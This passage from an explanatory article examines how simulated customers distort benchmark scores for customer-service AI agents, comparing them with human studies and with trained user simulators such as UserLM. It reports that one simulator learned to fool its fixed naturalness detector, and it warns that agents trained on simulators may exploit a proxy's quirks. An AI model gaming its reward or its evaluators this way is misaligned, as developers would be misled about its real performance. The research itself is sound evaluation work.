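Part of the underestimate on hard tasks probably comes from the way Seshadri and colleagues chose them. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Some tasks were therefore probably in the 0% group by chance, and the agent would have done better on them in a second round with the same simulated user. A simulated success rate of 0% also can't be an overestimate.

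Bad luck is a poor explanation for the overestimate on moderate tasks. The shop tasks averaged about 68% overall, so a second round would be more likely to raise a 60% score slightly than to lower it to 39%. But there were only three moderate tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the gap.

The two patterns are also compatible. The full benchmark contains more easy and moderate tasks than very hard ones, so overestimates on the easier tasks would outweigh underestimates on the hardest and inflate the overall score. In Seshadri and colleagues' evenly spread sample, the errors partly cancel out, so the simulator's estimate is only 5 points too high for Americans as a whole. Zhou and colleagues therefore provide better evidence about the benchmark's overall score. Seshadri and colleagues show that a small average error can hide large errors for particular tasks and groups, though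 their evidence for the direction of the error at each difficulty level is weak.

Their analysis of failures also suggests a different source of inflation from politeness. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault:

| At fault | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 49% | 24% |
| Customer | 40% | 62% |
| Both | 2% | 11% |
| Something else | 9% | 2% |

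People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them more often than the simulated user did. This may exaggerate the problem, because participants in both studies were playing a role. Someone pretending to want a clicky keyboard and a thermostat that works with Google Home may forget one of them, but a real customer is less likely to forget what they want. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to identify conversations in which participants had not followed the instructions well enough, and removed them. This should reduce the problem, but it may also have removed some realistic confusion.

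Real customers can also give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in τ-bench is instructed to stop only when it has achieved its goal. Participants paid to finish a task also have little reason to leave early, so neither comparison measures how many customers an agent would lose.

### Telling the simulator to be more human

One possible remedy is to describe human behaviour in the simulator's instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

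Seshadri and colleagues tried a smaller change, asking the simulated user to use polite words only once or twice. The calibration error fell by 4 to 6 points for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but rose by 2 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a name and city from a particular country reduced the error by 8 points for India but increased it by 9 for Kenya.

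### Models trained on real users' messages

Language models trained as assistants have learned to be clear, complete and agreeable, which makes them unrealistic as simulated customers. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained a model, UserLM-8B, to write the user's side of a conversation. They took about 384,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted. The model learned to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would end the conversation.

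Its messages looked much more human to an AI-text detector, which gave them an average human-likeness of 80%, compared with 90% for real users and at most 3% for assistants told to act as users. It was also much better at ending conversations when real users had ended them.

The assistant also completed fewer tasks with the new simulator. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but they did not have people do the same tasks. The simulator's faults may explain some of the drop. UserLM-8B conveyed only about three quarters of the necessary information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands that were not in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions.

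The human comparison on τ-bench supports that suspicion. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specially trained models than with human customers, with whom its success rate was 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Its calibration error was 0.140, compared with 0.096 for an ordinary GPT-4o, so a lower success rate did not mean a closer match to humans. The test was hard for UserLM-8B because it was trained on short summaries of chatbot conversations, not detailed instructions for customers.

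A successor addresses this weakness. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained UserLM-2.0 with reinforcement learning, using the reward

$$r=r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}}+r_{\text{naturalness}}+r_{\text{termination}}).$$

The quality term is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. The coverage term measures how much of the task the user conveys, and the termination term rewards the user for leaving only once it has conveyed everything. The naturalness term uses a second network trained to distinguish the simulator's messages from real ones. The program retrains this network every 25 steps, because the simulator soon learned to fool a fixed one by writing fewer, longer messages.

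Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it is of adequate quality, conveys at least 80% of the task, ends properly and fools at least one of three detectors:

| User | Task conveyed | Fooled a detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to act as a user | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

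The best earlier simulator from another group reached 14.1%. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's messages still recognises them easily, giving them an average 9% probability of being real, compared with 96% for real users' messages. When UserLM-2.0 had seven pieces of information to convey, only 13% of its conversations were valid. It was also trained only on chatbot conversations, without databases or tools, and Gul and colleagues did not measure whether it changes an assistant's success rate, so it is unknown how it would do as a τ-bench customer.

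### What simulated customers are good for

In 2024, a simulated customer cost Yao and colleagues 23 cents per shop task. It could also repeat a task any number of times without remembering earlier attempts. The researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times to find unclear instructions, which would be impractical with people, who learn the task as they go. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators using about 15,000 conversations. A developer who wants to check an agent after every update needs a test this cheap and repeatable.

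Failures with a simulated customer are also informative even if the customer is unrealistic, though successes are weaker evidence. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures by GPT-4o, they traced only four to faulty instructions. In most of the others, the agent had given wrong information, broken a rule or completed only part of a request. An agent that breaks the shop's rules with a patient, well-organised customer needs fixing, whoever its real customers are.

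The risk is greater when developers use simulated users for training as well as testing, a practice that *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes as increasingly common. An agent could then adapt to customers who volunteer all their information and rarely object, much as agents in Overcooked learned to exploit the quirks of a human proxy.

Checking that a simulator behaves like people overall may not catch its most harmful faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made simulated users worse in ten ways, such as telling them to approve broken work, and tested whether existing measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index ranked normal users above those that approved broken work only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten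 faults, but the measure that best detected approval of broken work failed when only half of a group of users had the fault.

Developers often only need to know which of two agents is better, and a simulator that overstated both agents' performance equally could still rank them correctly. Hathidara and colleagues report that an earlier project, SimulatorArena, found strong agreement between how simulated users and people ranked assistants, but only for mathematics tutoring and document writing. The two human studies on τ-bench can't show whether the rankings also agree for customer service, because each tested people with a single agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend first comparing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds.
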